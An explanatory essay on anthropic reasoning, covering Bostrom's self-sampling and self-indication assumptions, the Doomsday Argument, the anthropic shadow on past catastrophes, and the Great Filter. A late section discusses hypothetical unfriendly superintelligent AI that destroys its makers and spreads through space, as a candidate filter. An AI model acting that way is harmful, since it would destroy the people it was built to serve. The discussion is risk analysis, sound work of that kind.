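# How Bostrom's Anthropic Bias Has Been Used to Reason About Extinction and AI

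## What is anthropic reasoning, and does our place in human history show that extinction is near?

Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from evidence that exists only because someone is there to observe it. The name comes from cosmology, where physicists asked why the constants of nature seem to suit life. Since the late 1980s, philosophers and physicists have also applied it to how long humanity is likely to last. The best-known result is the Doomsday Argument, which uses the number of people born before us as evidence about how many will come after us. Its conclusion is that an early end is more probable than we thought.

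Most of the vocabulary of anthropic reasoning comes from Nick Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias* (2002). He begins with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which someone nets a hundred fish from a pond, all longer than six inches, and wonders whether the pond holds any smaller ones. If the mesh is too wide to hold small fish, the catch is no evidence either way. An observation selection effect is a bias of this kind that arises because there must be an observer to collect the evidence. However rare intelligent life is, everyone who asks how easily it evolves will live on a planet where it did, so the fact that it evolved on Earth does not show that it evolves easily. Asking every alien would not help, since they would all report the same thing about their own planets.

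Researchers have since looked for the same bias in the record of past catastrophes (the "anthropic shadow"), our failure to detect alien civilizations (the "Great Filter"), the idea that we live in a computer simulation, and the apparent importance of our century.

### Two rules for reasoning about yourself

Bostrom's central rule, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), is that you should reason as if you were a random draw from a set of actual observers, called your reference class. If 90% of the cells in a dungeon are blue and you cannot see the colour of yours, SSA gives a 90% chance that yours is blue.

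Anthropic reasoning becomes harder when the number of observers is uncertain. Bostrom's test case is a machine called the Incubator in an otherwise empty world. He works through it most fully in *Observation Selection Theory*, the book's tenth chapter. The machine tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the machine creates one person, with a black beard. If it lands heads, it creates two people, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. You wake in the dark as one of these people. Under SSA, the probability of tails is still one half, because someone would have woken up either way. Then the light comes on and you see that your beard is black. A black beard was certain on tails but had only an even chance on heads, so you should now put the probability of tails at two in three.

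The rival rule is the self-indication assumption, or SIA. Under SIA your existence is itself evidence, and it favours hypotheses in proportion to how many observers in your situation they predict. So in the dark you should think heads twice as likely as tails. When the light comes on, the black beard favours tails by two to one, and you are back at fifty-fifty. (Bostrom used the name for a principle added to SSA. Today it usually means a rule that stands on its own.)

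### From beards to human extinction

These rules entered the study of existential risk because the Incubator has the same structure as the question of how many humans there will ever be. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He wrote that we cannot handle these risks by trial and error, because nobody could learn from the error, and that most of the serious ones have no precedent. A forecaster can still assess the threats one at a time, as Bostrom did, from engineered viruses to a badly programmed superintelligence. The Doomsday Argument corrects the resulting estimate using only a count of births.

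The physicist Brandon Carter thought of the doomsday argument first but did not publish it, according to *The Doomsday Argument*, the sixth chapter of Bostrom's book. The philosopher John Leslie published it in 1989. Leslie hoped that people who accepted the argument would work harder to reduce the danger of extinction.

Roughly 100 billion humans came before you, so your birth rank, your position in the order of all human births, is about 100 billion. (Published figures run from 50 to 110 billion, and the book uses 60 billion.) Suppose there will be either 200 billion humans in all or 200 trillion, and that after considering nuclear war, pandemics and other risks, you give the smaller total a probability of 5%.

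Under SSA, you treat yourself as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. If the total is 200 billion, your chance of having any particular rank is 1 in 200 billion. If it is 200 trillion, the chance is 1 in 200 trillion. Your rank is therefore a thousand times more probable if the smaller total is correct. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating on evidence, you multiply your prior odds by that ratio. The prior odds of the smaller total were 5 to 95, or 1 to 19, so they become 1,000 to 19, a probability of about 98%.

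SIA adds a step before this one. The larger total contains a thousand times as many people, so your existence favours it by a thousand to one, and the probability of the smaller total drops from 5% to about 0.005%. Your birth rank then favours the smaller total by a thousand to one, which returns its probability to 5%.

| | 200 billion humans in all | 200 trillion humans in all |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | 5% | 95% |
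| SSA, after learning your birth rank | about 98% | about 2% |
| SIA, before learning your birth rank | about 0.005% | about 99.995% |
| SIA, after learning your birth rank | 5% | 95% |

Any rank below 200 billion gives the same 98%, because the strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio between the two totals.

The astrophysicist Richard Gott published a version of the argument in 1993 that leaves out the prior. He reasoned that if you come across something at a random moment in its existence, there is a 95% chance that its future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. Applied to the 60 billion humans born so far, this gives a 95% chance that between 1.5 billion and 2.3 trillion more will be born. Bostrom rejects this version because it ignores what else we know. Someone who is part of a plot to blow up Stonehenge tonight should not estimate its future from its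 age, and we too know a good deal about the dangers we face. Leslie's version, shown in the table, starts from that knowledge.

Sober (2003), in *An empirical critique of two versions of the doomsday argument*, objects that both versions depend on assumptions about the sampling process behind our observations, and holds that such assumptions have testable consequences. Bostrom holds that SSA only specifies how confident you should be of having a particular birth rank, given the total number of humans who will ever live, and does not describe a physical process.

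### Why the quick refutations fail and the argument still does not prove its conclusion

Most people think the Doomsday argument must contain a simple mistake when they first hear it. Bostrom had encountered more than a hundred objections, many of them inconsistent with one another, and he answers the stronger ones in chapter 7, *Invalid Objections Against the Doomsday Argument*.

A single observation can be strong evidence when the hypotheses differ greatly. Suppose a coin toss selects one of two urns, one holding ten numbered balls and the other a million, and you draw ball number 7. You should now be 99.999% sure that you have the ten-ball urn. A Cro-Magnon who used the argument would have been wrong, but if all humans guess that they are not among the first tenth of humans ever to live, nine in ten of them will be right. Kevin Korb and Jonathan Oliver argued that the shift becomes smaller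 if you consider many more possible totals for the number of humans. Bostrom replied that lengthening a list of hypotheses makes nobody safer, and that even in their example the expected number of humans falls by more than two fifths.

He nevertheless thinks the argument is inconclusive because it depends on the reference class. Leslie had suggested that you may choose the class to suit your question, as long as you adjust your prior to match. As a counterexample, Bostrom considers the class of people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA, and assumes that it will die out exactly when humanity does. You come much earlier in this class than in humanity as a whole, so the same prior for extinction by 2100 leads to two different probabilities, and no adjustment of the prior makes both of them right.

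The tenth chapter offers a way to avoid the conclusion. Bostrom applies the random draw to observer-moments, brief stretches of an observer's life. In the Incubator, the argument for putting tails at two in three applies a judgement made in the dark after the lights come on. But the observer-moment in the light has different information, and no rule requires it to share a reference class with the observer-moments in the dark or with the white-bearded person. If it is alone in its class, the probability of tails returns to one in two. You may likewise leave much later humans out of your reference class, which removes the doomsday shift.

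This freedom has limits. If your class contains only observer-moments you could not tell apart from your own, then in a universe so large that somebody makes every possible observation, your observations could not favour one cosmological theory over another. If your class contains everyone, you get results like the one in Bostrom's story of lazy Adam. Adam and Eve know that a child of theirs would lead to billions of descendants, and they firmly resolve to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. Being among the first two of billions would be so improbable that Adam can expect the deer to appear. Between these extremes, Bostrom suspects that the choice of class stays partly subjective. On his account, one person can accept the 98% and another can reject it without either making an error of reasoning.

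### SIA and the Presumptuous Philosopher

SIA would defeat the argument more simply, but Bostrom rejects it, mainly because of a thought experiment he calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the possible theories of everything to two, which are equally well supported. The cosmos contains a trillion trillion observers under the first theory and a trillion times as many under the second. The physicists are about to run a simple experiment to decide between them when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the second theory is already a trillion times likelier. SIA implies that the philosopher is right. Knowing our birth rank cancelled this effect in the case of humanity, but it can't do so here, because none of us knows our rank among all the observers in the cosmos. SIA even makes it certain that the universe is infinite if there is any chance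 that it is, and Bostrom does not believe that anyone can settle that question by reasoning alone.

Only people who exist can think of themselves as samples, and you could never have discovered that you did not exist. Bostrom concludes that your existence counts against theories on which observers like you would probably not arise at all, but otherwise has no bearing on which theory is true. *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* likewise finds the arguments for the self-indication assumption (SIA) flawed or inconclusive and calls it an ad hoc hypothesis.

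The physicist Ken Olum, in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, starts from the opposite principle, that we should treat possible observers in the same way as actual ones. You are then more likely to exist at all in a long-lived race than in a short-lived one, and the chance of disaster is what one would ordinarily estimate. An online forum post, *Solving the Doomsday argument*, reaches the same answer by counting. If small and large universes are equally common, half of all the people with your birth rank live in small ones, so your rank is no evidence about which kind you live in. SSA correctly answers a different question. If a time traveller picked one human at random from all of history and got you, that would be a bad sign, but ordinarily nobody has made such a draw.

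*Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, an article in the philosophy journal *Synthese*, argues that anyone who rejects the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) must accept the Doomsday Argument and even stranger conclusions. In one example, a machine guarantees humanity a very long and populous future unless the next hundred hands of a certain poker game are all royal flushes. If that future is populous enough, our being this early in it is less probable than the flushes, so an opponent of SIA should expect the flushes. In a milder case, a bomb destroys the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. Under SIA, the flushes and the 47 keep their ordinary chances. The article also argues that opponents of SIA cannot avoid these conclusions by narrowing the reference class. If two hypotheses start out equally likely and only one entails what you observe, your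 observation favours that one, however the class is drawn.

SIA makes you extremely confident about the size of the universe, while SSA with a broad reference class makes you confident about poker hands that nobody has dealt yet. The second problem seems more serious for forecasting human survival, because a forecast shouldn't override known chances. This doesn't prove SIA, because Bostrom's narrower reference class also avoids the conclusions about the deer and the royal flushes, though he admits that choosing the class is subjective.

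### Other civilisations, and two attempts to settle the matter

The existence of other civilisations changes what both rules imply. Bostrom imagines that we know of a million small civilisations with 200 billion people each and a million large ones with 200 trillion each. Most people live in large civilisations, so under SSA the fact that you are human favours humanity being large by a thousand to one. The fact that you are among the first 200 billion humans favours humanity being small by the same factor. The two cancel, leaving you with your ordinary estimate of the dangers without needing SIA. If you do not know the proportions of small and large civilisations, the argument still has force, but it becomes evidence that small civilisations are common.

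In *Philosophical Implications of Inflationary Cosmology*, Knobe, Olum and Vilenkin extend this reasoning to the whole universe. They argue from the theory of cosmic inflation that the universe is infinite, and from quantum mechanics that only finitely many histories can unfold in any finite region. Every physically possible history then happens infinitely often, so every possible fate befalls infinitely many civilisations exactly like ours. They conclude that in such a universe the Doomsday Argument applies only to effects that change the average lifetime of all civilisations. It would cover a technology that every civilisation discovers and few survive, but not a comet on course for Earth.

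Simpson's *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) builds a forecast on a similar picture and denies that SIA avoids its pessimistic conclusion. It treats each civilisation as an urn and its members as balls numbered in order of birth. Finding our own place in history is like pouring all the urns into one and drawing a ball numbered around 100 billion. The total number of balls drops out of the derivation, so favouring worlds with more observers has no effect. The draw is still evidence against a large average urn. Simpson assumes that the sizes of civilisations follow a Pareto distribution, as city sizes do. Above our birth rank, the probability that humanity will total N people then falls off as 1/N², which gives an even chance that fewer people are still to come than have already lived. Simpson estimates the risk of global catastrophe over the coming century at about 0.2% a year, or some 18% in total.

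However, the denial that SIA helps depends on Simpson's assumption that the total number of observers is independent of the average size of a civilisation, so that smaller average sizes mean more civilisations. If the number of civilisations is independent of their average size instead, worlds with larger civilisations contain more observers. SIA makes those worlds proportionally more probable, which cancels the shift as it did in the table.

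In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (October 2026) tried to remove the reference class problem altogether. They imagine a reasoner, Alice, and multiply the probability that someone with exactly her memories exists by the probability that she is the one selected from among all observers. Her memories include her birth rank, so she can appear at only one point in human history, however long it runs. Her existence therefore only rules out totals below her rank. Her selection contributes a factor of 1/N, where N is the total number of humans. This is the SSA answer, and for the two hypotheses above it again gives 98%. A factor of N like SIA's would appear only if Alice's description left out her rank, and adding the rank would then introduce a second factor of 1/N that cancels it.

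Brewer and colleagues argue that the difficulty with the reference class comes from working with population sizes instead of fractions. Alice might count herself among *Homo sapiens* or among the whole genus *Homo*. Her share of the genus equals her share of the species multiplied by the species' share of the genus. Widening the class adds one more unknown fraction but doesn't change the inference about the species, as long as the class is at least as large as the group in question. If Alice's class contains only herself, the 1/N disappears.

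Whether Brewer and colleagues have answered Bostrom depends on that proviso. Bostrom avoided the doomsday conclusion by using a reference class that leaves out later humans, and they consider any such class too small for a question about all humans. They support this with intuitive arguments and leave a formal theory of reference classes to later work. Their result should therefore reassure people who already include future humans but worry about exactly where to draw the line, though it offers much less to someone who doubts that future humans belong in the class at all. They also describe the 1/N factor as modest, which is fair when the totals being compared are close, but it is a factor of a thousand when one total is a thousand times the other.

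### What the argument leaves open even if it is sound

The 98% figure depends on starting with a 5% probability for the smaller total. Someone who starts with one chance in a million should end at about one in a thousand, and can still expect a long future.

The argument also doesn't show when extinction would happen, because it counts births rather than years. If 200 billion humans are ever born, about 100 billion are still to come. A steady population of 12 billion with lifespans of 80 years would produce them in under 700 years. With a tenth as many births a year, it would take nearly 7,000 years, and a population that shrank far enough could last for millions. A birth rank contains no information about the cause of extinction either. Asteroids, engineered viruses and nuclear war affect the calculation only through the prior, so it raises the probability of early extinction without showing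 which of them to guard against.

The total number of humans could stop growing early without an extinction. Bostrom notes that humans might evolve, or re-engineer themselves, into "posthumans" who belong to a different reference class. The argument would then show only that this change is likely to come before vastly more humans have lived. Leslie thought it unlikely that human thought would be transferred, within the next few centuries, to machines that people would be willing to call human. Bostrom answered in 2002 that many who had studied the question expected machines with human-level thought in the first half of this century. If such machines succeed us and fall outside our reference class, the total could stop at 200 billion while a large civilisation continues. If they fall inside it, they count towards the total, and the argument is evidence against there ever being very many of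 them.

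## Does our survival so far hide the true risk of catastrophe?

The Doomsday Argument adjusts an existing estimate of the dangers we face. For asteroids, supervolcanoes and other natural hazards, that estimate comes largely from the record of past disasters. But nobody can find in that record a disaster that would have prevented their own existence. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this gap in the record an "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes the world look safer than it is. Other researchers have tried to correct for the effect, but the philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that no correction is needed.

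### How survivors could undercount disasters

The simplest model in the 2010 paper has one possible catastrophe, such as a supervolcanic eruption on the scale of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. It happens in a given million years with probability P, and humans survive it with probability Q. Suppose P is 0.5 and Q is 0.1. Of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption, and humans survive in all of them. The other 500 have an eruption, and humans survive in 50. Humans are therefore alive to study the geology in 550 worlds, and only 50 of those, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true probability was 1 in 2, which the paper describes as 5.5 times the initial estimate we would make from the geological record.

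In general the ratio is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates". *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (Ćirković, 2007) gives an intuitive reason. We can expect a large catastrophe tomorrow, but not traces of one that happened yesterday, because we would not be here to find them.

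The bias should affect hazards that could have destroyed our species or its ancestors, whose frequency is uncertain, and which we know mainly from traces on Earth. Ćirković and colleagues list asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and extreme solar flares. They expect the bias to be weaker where astronomers have other evidence. For example, astronomers can search for asteroids directly with telescopes and observe stars exploding in other galaxies.

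The paper offers a possible illustration by plotting the size of known impact craters against their age, which shows very few large, recent ones. This is weak evidence, because large impacts are rare, so a short recent period would contain few of them anyway. In an online discussion, *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*, a reader replotted the crater data and found even less sign of a shadow, with an impact in the part of the graph that should have been empty.

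The paper also criticises a well-known argument about particle accelerators. In 1983 the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered whether an accelerator could set off vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. They reasoned that cosmic rays with far more energy than any accelerator could produce had struck the Earth and Moon for about 4.5 billion years without setting it off. Ćirković and colleagues answer that Q is zero for vacuum decay, so everyone who checks will find that their planet has survived, however frequent vacuum decay is. They find the same error in a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider. They accept that accelerators produce far fewer risky collisions than nature does, but this shows only that accelerators add little to the natural risk, not that the natural risk is small.

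### Two attempts to correct the record

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had already found a way to put an upper limit on the natural risk without relying on the Earth's survival. For most cosmic disasters, they could use evidence from other planets and stars. No planet from Mercury to Neptune has turned into a black hole, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old. Vacuum decay leaves no such evidence, since we would see it only at the moment it destroyed us.

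To estimate the risk of vacuum decay, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of the Earth's formation. Suppose sterilising events strike each region of space at random, on average once every τ years, so that a region's chance of lasting t years is e^(−t/τ). If τ is short, few regions last long enough for late-forming planets to produce observers, so nearly all observers live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they calculated that an observer would have less than a 5% chance of living on a planet that formed so late if τ were below 2.5 billion years, and less than a 0.1% chance if τ were below 1.1 billion years. The result doesn't depend on how long observers take to evolve, because that delay reduces the number of observers on early and late planets by the same factor.

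They therefore put the rate of sterilising events below about one in a billion years. An earlier safety report had suggested that such disasters happen naturally at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would cause them, so the annual risk from accelerators is at most one in a trillion. The calculation applies SSA, with every observer in the universe in the reference class. It covers only events unrelated to human activity that permanently sterilise a planet.

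Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated the risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the risk of extinction had been 1 in 14,000 every year, our species would have had about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long, so they consider it almost certain that the true risk is lower. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance would have been about one in ten, so they consider it likely, but not almost certain, that the risk is below that level. Using the 2 million years that the whole genus *Homo* has existed, they conclude that the annual risk is likely below 1 in 870,000.

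They then tested whether a selection effect could have produced this long record. A species may need a long time to become able to date its own fossils, in which case every species that does so will find a long past. They modelled this in four ways. In the first, a species gains the ability through a single chance event, equally likely in any year. Even if that event normally takes billions of years, the bounds rise by less than a factor of two, and the 1-in-14,000 bound by a factor of only about 1.2. The bounds rise so little because, if extinction were common, the few species that gained the ability would have gained it early and would find a short past. With one extinction every 1,000 years on average, that past would typically be only about 1,000 years.

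In the other models, the event becomes more likely over time, requires several steps, or takes a fixed amount of time. The bounds fail if the fixed time is close to 200,000 years, or if there are so many steps that early success is almost impossible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think such models implausible. At one extinction per 10,000 years, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is well below one in a hundred million. A rate that high could explain our record only if early observers were even less probable than that. They also point out that some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before this became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

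The bounds also agree with the extinction rates of fossil mammals and with the 1.7 million years that *Homo erectus* lasted. Supervolcanoes come closest to the bound. One estimate puts eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres at one every 17,000 years, which would nearly reach the bound if each one killed everybody. Ćirković and colleagues had cited a theory that the Toba eruption reduced humanity to about 1,000 people. However, human communities in South Africa thrived before and after Toba, and most other great apes show no population crash at the time. Our existence doesn't depend on what happened to the other apes, so a selection effect can't explain why their populations didn't crash.

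### The Martian and the barking dog

Thomas thinks these corrections address a bias that does not exist. In Thomas's example, there is one Earthling in each generation, and Jack is the latest in a long line. Before each generation, a supervolcano erupts with unknown probability P, and life on Earth survives each eruption with known probability Q. Jack learns from the geological record what fraction of the generations were preceded by an eruption. Thomas argues that if there have been enough generations, Jack should conclude that P is close to that fraction.

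The argument starts with an analogy in which a coin landing heads represents an eruption and a dog's bark represents extinction. Jacob tosses the coin many times and becomes confident that its chance of landing heads is close to the frequency he has seen. His dog sometimes barks when she sees heads, but she stays silent throughout. Jacob learns nothing more about the coin from her silence, because once he knows how many heads there were, the chance of silence depends only on how easily she barks.

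Now suppose that Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. She studies the Earth and learns what Jack knows about its eruptions. Jill would still have existed if life on Earth had died out, so there is no anthropic shadow for her, and she can reason about eruptions as Jacob reasons about heads. She and Jack both know Q, the number of eruptions, and that Earth still has an inhabitant. The only relevant difference in their evidence is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Whatever the value of P, someone with only their shared evidence would be equally likely to be Jack or Jill, so learning which one they are would tell them nothing about P. Jack can therefore trust the record if Jill can.

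Thomas also explains why Eddington's fishing net is a misleading comparison. Catching only large fish in a wide mesh is uninformative because we assume that the mesh size is unrelated to what lives in the pond. If someone had designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, the wide mesh would be evidence that there were no small ones. Jack's place in a long line of survivors is likewise evidence that fatal eruptions are rare.

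The figure of 5.5 comes from assuming that P is 1/2. If Jack already knew that, and knew that life had survived, he should expect to find eruptions before only 1 in 11 generations. It doesn't follow that if he finds 1 in 11, he should believe that P is 1/2. Thomas calls that inference base-rate neglect, like reading a medical test without considering how common the disease is. Before Jack counts any eruptions, the long survival of life is strong evidence that P is low. Finding eruptions before 1 in 11 generations is then evidence for a higher value. The two effects cancel, so his estimate of P should end up close to 1 in 11.

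A formula in the 2010 paper supports this. Ćirković and colleagues extend their model to N possible disasters, of which observers find k in their past. The probability of each disaster, α, and the probability that it is fatal, β, are unknown. Given the record and the observers' survival, the probability of any pair of values is proportional to α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) (1 − β)^k. Whatever β is, this is highest when α equals k/N, the observed frequency.

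Thomas objects that both corrections take the existence of observers for granted instead of counting it as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom assume that observers evolved, and ask only what the Earth's late formation adds. But our full evidence includes that no vacuum decay has reached us in the 13.7 billion years since the Big Bang. Using all of it moves the 95% bound on the typical time between events only from 2.5 to 4.5 billion years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues likewise assume that humans lasted long enough to become observers. If that also counts as evidence, all four of their models, including the fixed-time one, return the original bounds.

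### One eruption in eleven periods

Thomas's argument assumes Jill's confidence that an eruption will happen should match its known chance, even though eruptions affect how many people will ever live. Some people reject this principle. Under SSA, confidence should not always match the known chance, as the royal flushes in the previous section showed. Whether the anthropic shadow is real therefore depends partly on the choice between SSA and SIA.

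Suppose that a planet has gone through 11 periods with one eruption, which its inhabitants' ancestors survived. Q is 0.1, and you begin by thinking it equally likely that the chance of an eruption in each period is 1/2 or 1/11. A planet's chance of keeping its life through all 11 periods is (1 − 0.9P)^11. Its chance of having exactly one eruption and surviving it is 11 × P × (1 − P)^10 × 0.1. For a million such planets, this gives:

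| | Rate of 1/11 | Rate of 1/2 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planets where life survives | about 391,000 | about 1,390 | 281 to 1 for the low rate |
| Surviving planets with one eruption | about 38,600 | about 540 | 72 to 1 for the low rate |
| Their share of all surviving planets | 9.9% | 38.6% | 3.9 to 1 for the high rate |

The whole record favours the low rate by about 72 to 1, so if you started from even odds, you would give the low rate a probability of nearly 99%. If you take survival as given, the rest of the record favours the high rate by about 4 to 1, and from the same starting odds you would give the low rate a probability of about 20%.

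SIA uses the second row, which counts the planets with your record, so there is no shadow. Under SSA, the answer depends on what else exists. If yours is the only planet, SSA gives the same answer as SIA, because your existence counts against a theory on which there would probably have been nobody. But suppose the universe holds a great many such planets, all with the same eruption rate, and observers appear only after the 11 periods, in equal numbers on every surviving planet. Somebody then exists under either theory, so your existence no longer counts against either. SSA then uses the third row, the share of observers who would find your record, and this favours the high rate.

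This version of the shadow depends heavily on the choice of reference class. If every planet has a safe neighbour like Jill's Mars, with as many observers as a surviving planet has, and the reference class includes those neighbours, then SSA favours the low rate by about 52 to 1 for both Jack and Jill. Adding more safe observers brings the ratio closer to 72 to 1. To keep the shadow, you would have to restrict the class mostly to observers whose planets had to survive this hazard. Ćirković and colleagues do not specify a reference class or argue for such a restriction. For natural hazards, Thomas's advice to take the record at face value seems the better default.

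### Nuclear war and other risks with a short record

The anthropic shadow has had a modest role in the wider literature on extinction. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012), Bostrom argues that natural risks are unlikely to destroy us in the next hundred years because humanity has survived them for hundreds of thousands of years. He adds in a footnote that the shadow may weaken this argument somewhat. He expects most of the risk to come from human activity, particularly from future biotechnology, nanotechnology and machine intelligence, and we have no record of surviving those. As Thomas notes, Toby Ord also says in *The Precipice* (2020) that the shadow leads to a form of survivorship bias.

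The main problem with estimating such risks is that the record is short. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949. If the risk of extinction had been 1% in every year since, we would still have had a 46% chance of being here. Our survival is therefore weak evidence against a risk of that size, even if we count it in full. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly argues in *Extinction of the human species* that any estimate is deeply uncertain, because extinction would take something that has either been very improbable historically or never happened before.

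Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, argues that if the anthropic shadow is real, a sterilising natural disaster may be long overdue, and unexpectedly small human actions could trigger it. His main example is runaway global warming. If Thomas is right, the long survival of life on Earth is evidence that no such disaster is overdue, but it is weaker evidence about how the climate would respond to a disturbance unlike any in the past.

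An anthropic shadow could also affect the statistics of war. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) treats survivorship bias as negligible for wars before 1960, when a conflict was very unlikely to affect all of humanity, but considers the risk much higher since then. Even so, the correction for nuclear war should be small. If the annual chance of nuclear war is either 1% or 5%, the 77 years without one since 1949 favour the lower figure by about 24 to 1. If one nuclear war in ten would kill everyone, and we take our survival as given, the record still favours the lower figure by about 18 to 1, because most nuclear wars would leave people to record them.

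Near misses leave everyone alive, so observers can count them as easily as Jacob counts heads. But we don't know how close each one came to war, whereas Thomas's Jack knows how deadly eruptions are. The outcomes give us some evidence. If ten crises had each carried a 25% chance of nuclear war, the probability of avoiding war in all of them would have been about 6%. At 2% each, it would have been about 82%. Getting through ten crises without a war therefore favours the lower figure by about 15 to 1. The anthropic shadow could cancel this only if nearly every nuclear war would have killed everyone.

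Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the best-known near miss, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, to compare human-made risks with natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the crisis at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would cause extinction, the risk in that year alone was more than four times their most cautious upper bound for all natural causes. The comparison depends on Kennedy's guess and the assumed extinction rate, and they acknowledge that estimates of human-made risk are much more speculative than their bounds on natural risk.

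## What do a silent sky and simulated worlds imply about our survival?

Human history contains only one technological civilisation, so we can't use it to estimate how often such civilisations destroy themselves. The sky offers some indirect evidence. The observable universe contains about 10²² stars, many much older than the Sun, and astronomers have seen no sign that a civilisation from any of them has spread through space. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) argued in *The Great Filter* that something must therefore stop almost all dead matter from giving rise to such a civilisation. He called this obstacle the Great Filter and asked how much of it humanity has already passed.

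### Behind us or ahead of us?

Hanson listed nine steps from a suitable star system to a "colonization explosion", including the first reproducing molecules, complex cells, sexual reproduction and tool-using animals with big brains. Humanity is at the eighth step. At least one step must be far less probable than it looks. If that step is behind us, we are a rare success and may have a long future, but if it is ahead, nearly every civilisation that gets this far fails to spread. Our prospects are therefore worse if it was easy for life to reach our stage.

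Even a small part of the filter would be dangerous if it lay ahead of us. Suppose one star in 10^22 produces a civilisation that spreads, and the steps ahead of us make up a tenth of the filter on a logarithmic scale. Our chance of getting through them would then be 1 in 10^2.2, or about 0.6%.

This is why Bostrom (2008), in *Where Are They?*, hoped Mars would turn out to be sterile. Because of the observation selection effect, life on Earth is no evidence that life begins easily. A second, independent origin in our solar system would be evidence, because we would have existed without it. It would suggest that life has begun millions of times across the galaxy, which would make an early filter less likely. Fossils of a vertebrate-like animal would be much worse news than bacteria, because they would show that more of the early steps are easy.

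Some critics object that the search for alien life has barely begun. In their review *The Great Filter*, Wilman, Nicholson and Haqq-Misra (2026) reply that Hanson's last step is an explosion of colonisation that we would readily have detected by now. But the silence alone is only modest evidence of danger. It rules out worlds in which life reaches our stage easily and then spreads easily. If you already thought there was at least a 50% chance that our past contains a very improbable step, ruling out those worlds can at most double the probability you assign to a late filter.

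### Why an expanding AI can't be the filter

A late filter has to stop virtually every civilisation. Bostrom considers asteroids and supervolcanoes unlikely candidates, because some civilisations would escape them by luck, and any one of those could colonise the galaxy. A better candidate is a technology that nearly every civilisation discovers and that destroys almost all of them. His list of existential risks in the same essay includes a superintelligent AI with destructive goals.

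An AI that destroyed its makers and then spread through space would not explain the silent sky, as Gregory Lewis points out in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (2012; UFAI means "unfriendly AI"). From a distance, such an AI would look like any other expanding civilisation. If it travelled at almost the speed of light, it would arrive soon after the first light from its expansion, so its victims might see an empty sky until shortly before it reached them. But unless such AIs were very rare, they would by now have left few places where anyone could look at the sky. If they are rare, something else must be stopping most planets from producing them.

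Wilman and colleagues discuss a 2024 proposal by the astronomer Michael Garrett that artificial superintelligence may end technological civilisations within 100 to 200 years. They find its implications for the filter "less clear-cut", partly because an AI might be better suited to long space voyages than its makers. For AI to be the filter, it would have to destroy its makers and then either perish too or never spread into space.

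The silent sky is therefore no reason to worry less about AI. If the filter is behind us, expanding AI could be the main danger for the few civilisations that get this far.

### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

In March 2010 Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday the filter is ahead* that SIA, which favours worlds with more observers in our situation, puts most of the filter in our future. Consider two worlds. In the first, one planet reaches our stage, and its civilisation then spreads through space. In the second, 1,000 planets reach our stage, but only one of their civilisations spreads. We can't tell which world we are in, so suppose we start by thinking them equally likely.

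Your chance of belonging to a civilisation that spreads is 100% in the first world and 0.1% in the second, which averages to about 50%. SIA then makes the second world 1,000 times likelier than the first, because it has 1,000 times as many civilisations like ours. You are then equally likely to be in any of 1,001 civilisations, and only two of them spread, so your chance falls to about 0.2%.

Grace's diagram has three planets and three equally likely positions for the filter. Under SIA, knowing that we are at the middle stage raises the probability that the filter is ahead from one in three to three in five. With a realistic number of planets, that probability would be close to one.

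The 0.2% covers anything from Earth that might spread, including an AI that had killed us. Anyone who accepts the figure should therefore think it very unlikely that an AI will kill us and then spread, and should worry more about dangers that would leave Earth silent.

SIA leads to this result even though it blocks the Doomsday Argument. Grace explains why in *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument*. Once you know your birth rank, SIA no longer favours a larger total number of humans. But we don't know how many planets have reached our stage, and SIA favours a large number. The silent sky limits how many can have gone further, so the more planets have reached our stage, the smaller the share that get past it.

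Grace's thesis, *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter* (2010), also examines two other rules. One is full non-indexical conditioning, or conditioning on everything you know except which observer you are. It favours worlds where someone is more likely to have exactly your experiences. That is more likely if there are more civilisations at our stage, so its results are generally similar to SIA's.

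The result under the other rule, SSA, depends on the reference class. Suppose a civilisation that spreads eventually has a billion times as many people as a planet at our stage. If your class includes those people, people at our stage make up about one in a billion of the first world's population and one in a million of the second's. The second world again becomes about 1,000 times likelier, and your chance of spreading is again 0.2%. If your class includes only people at our stage, your position is equally typical in both worlds, and the chance stays at 50%.

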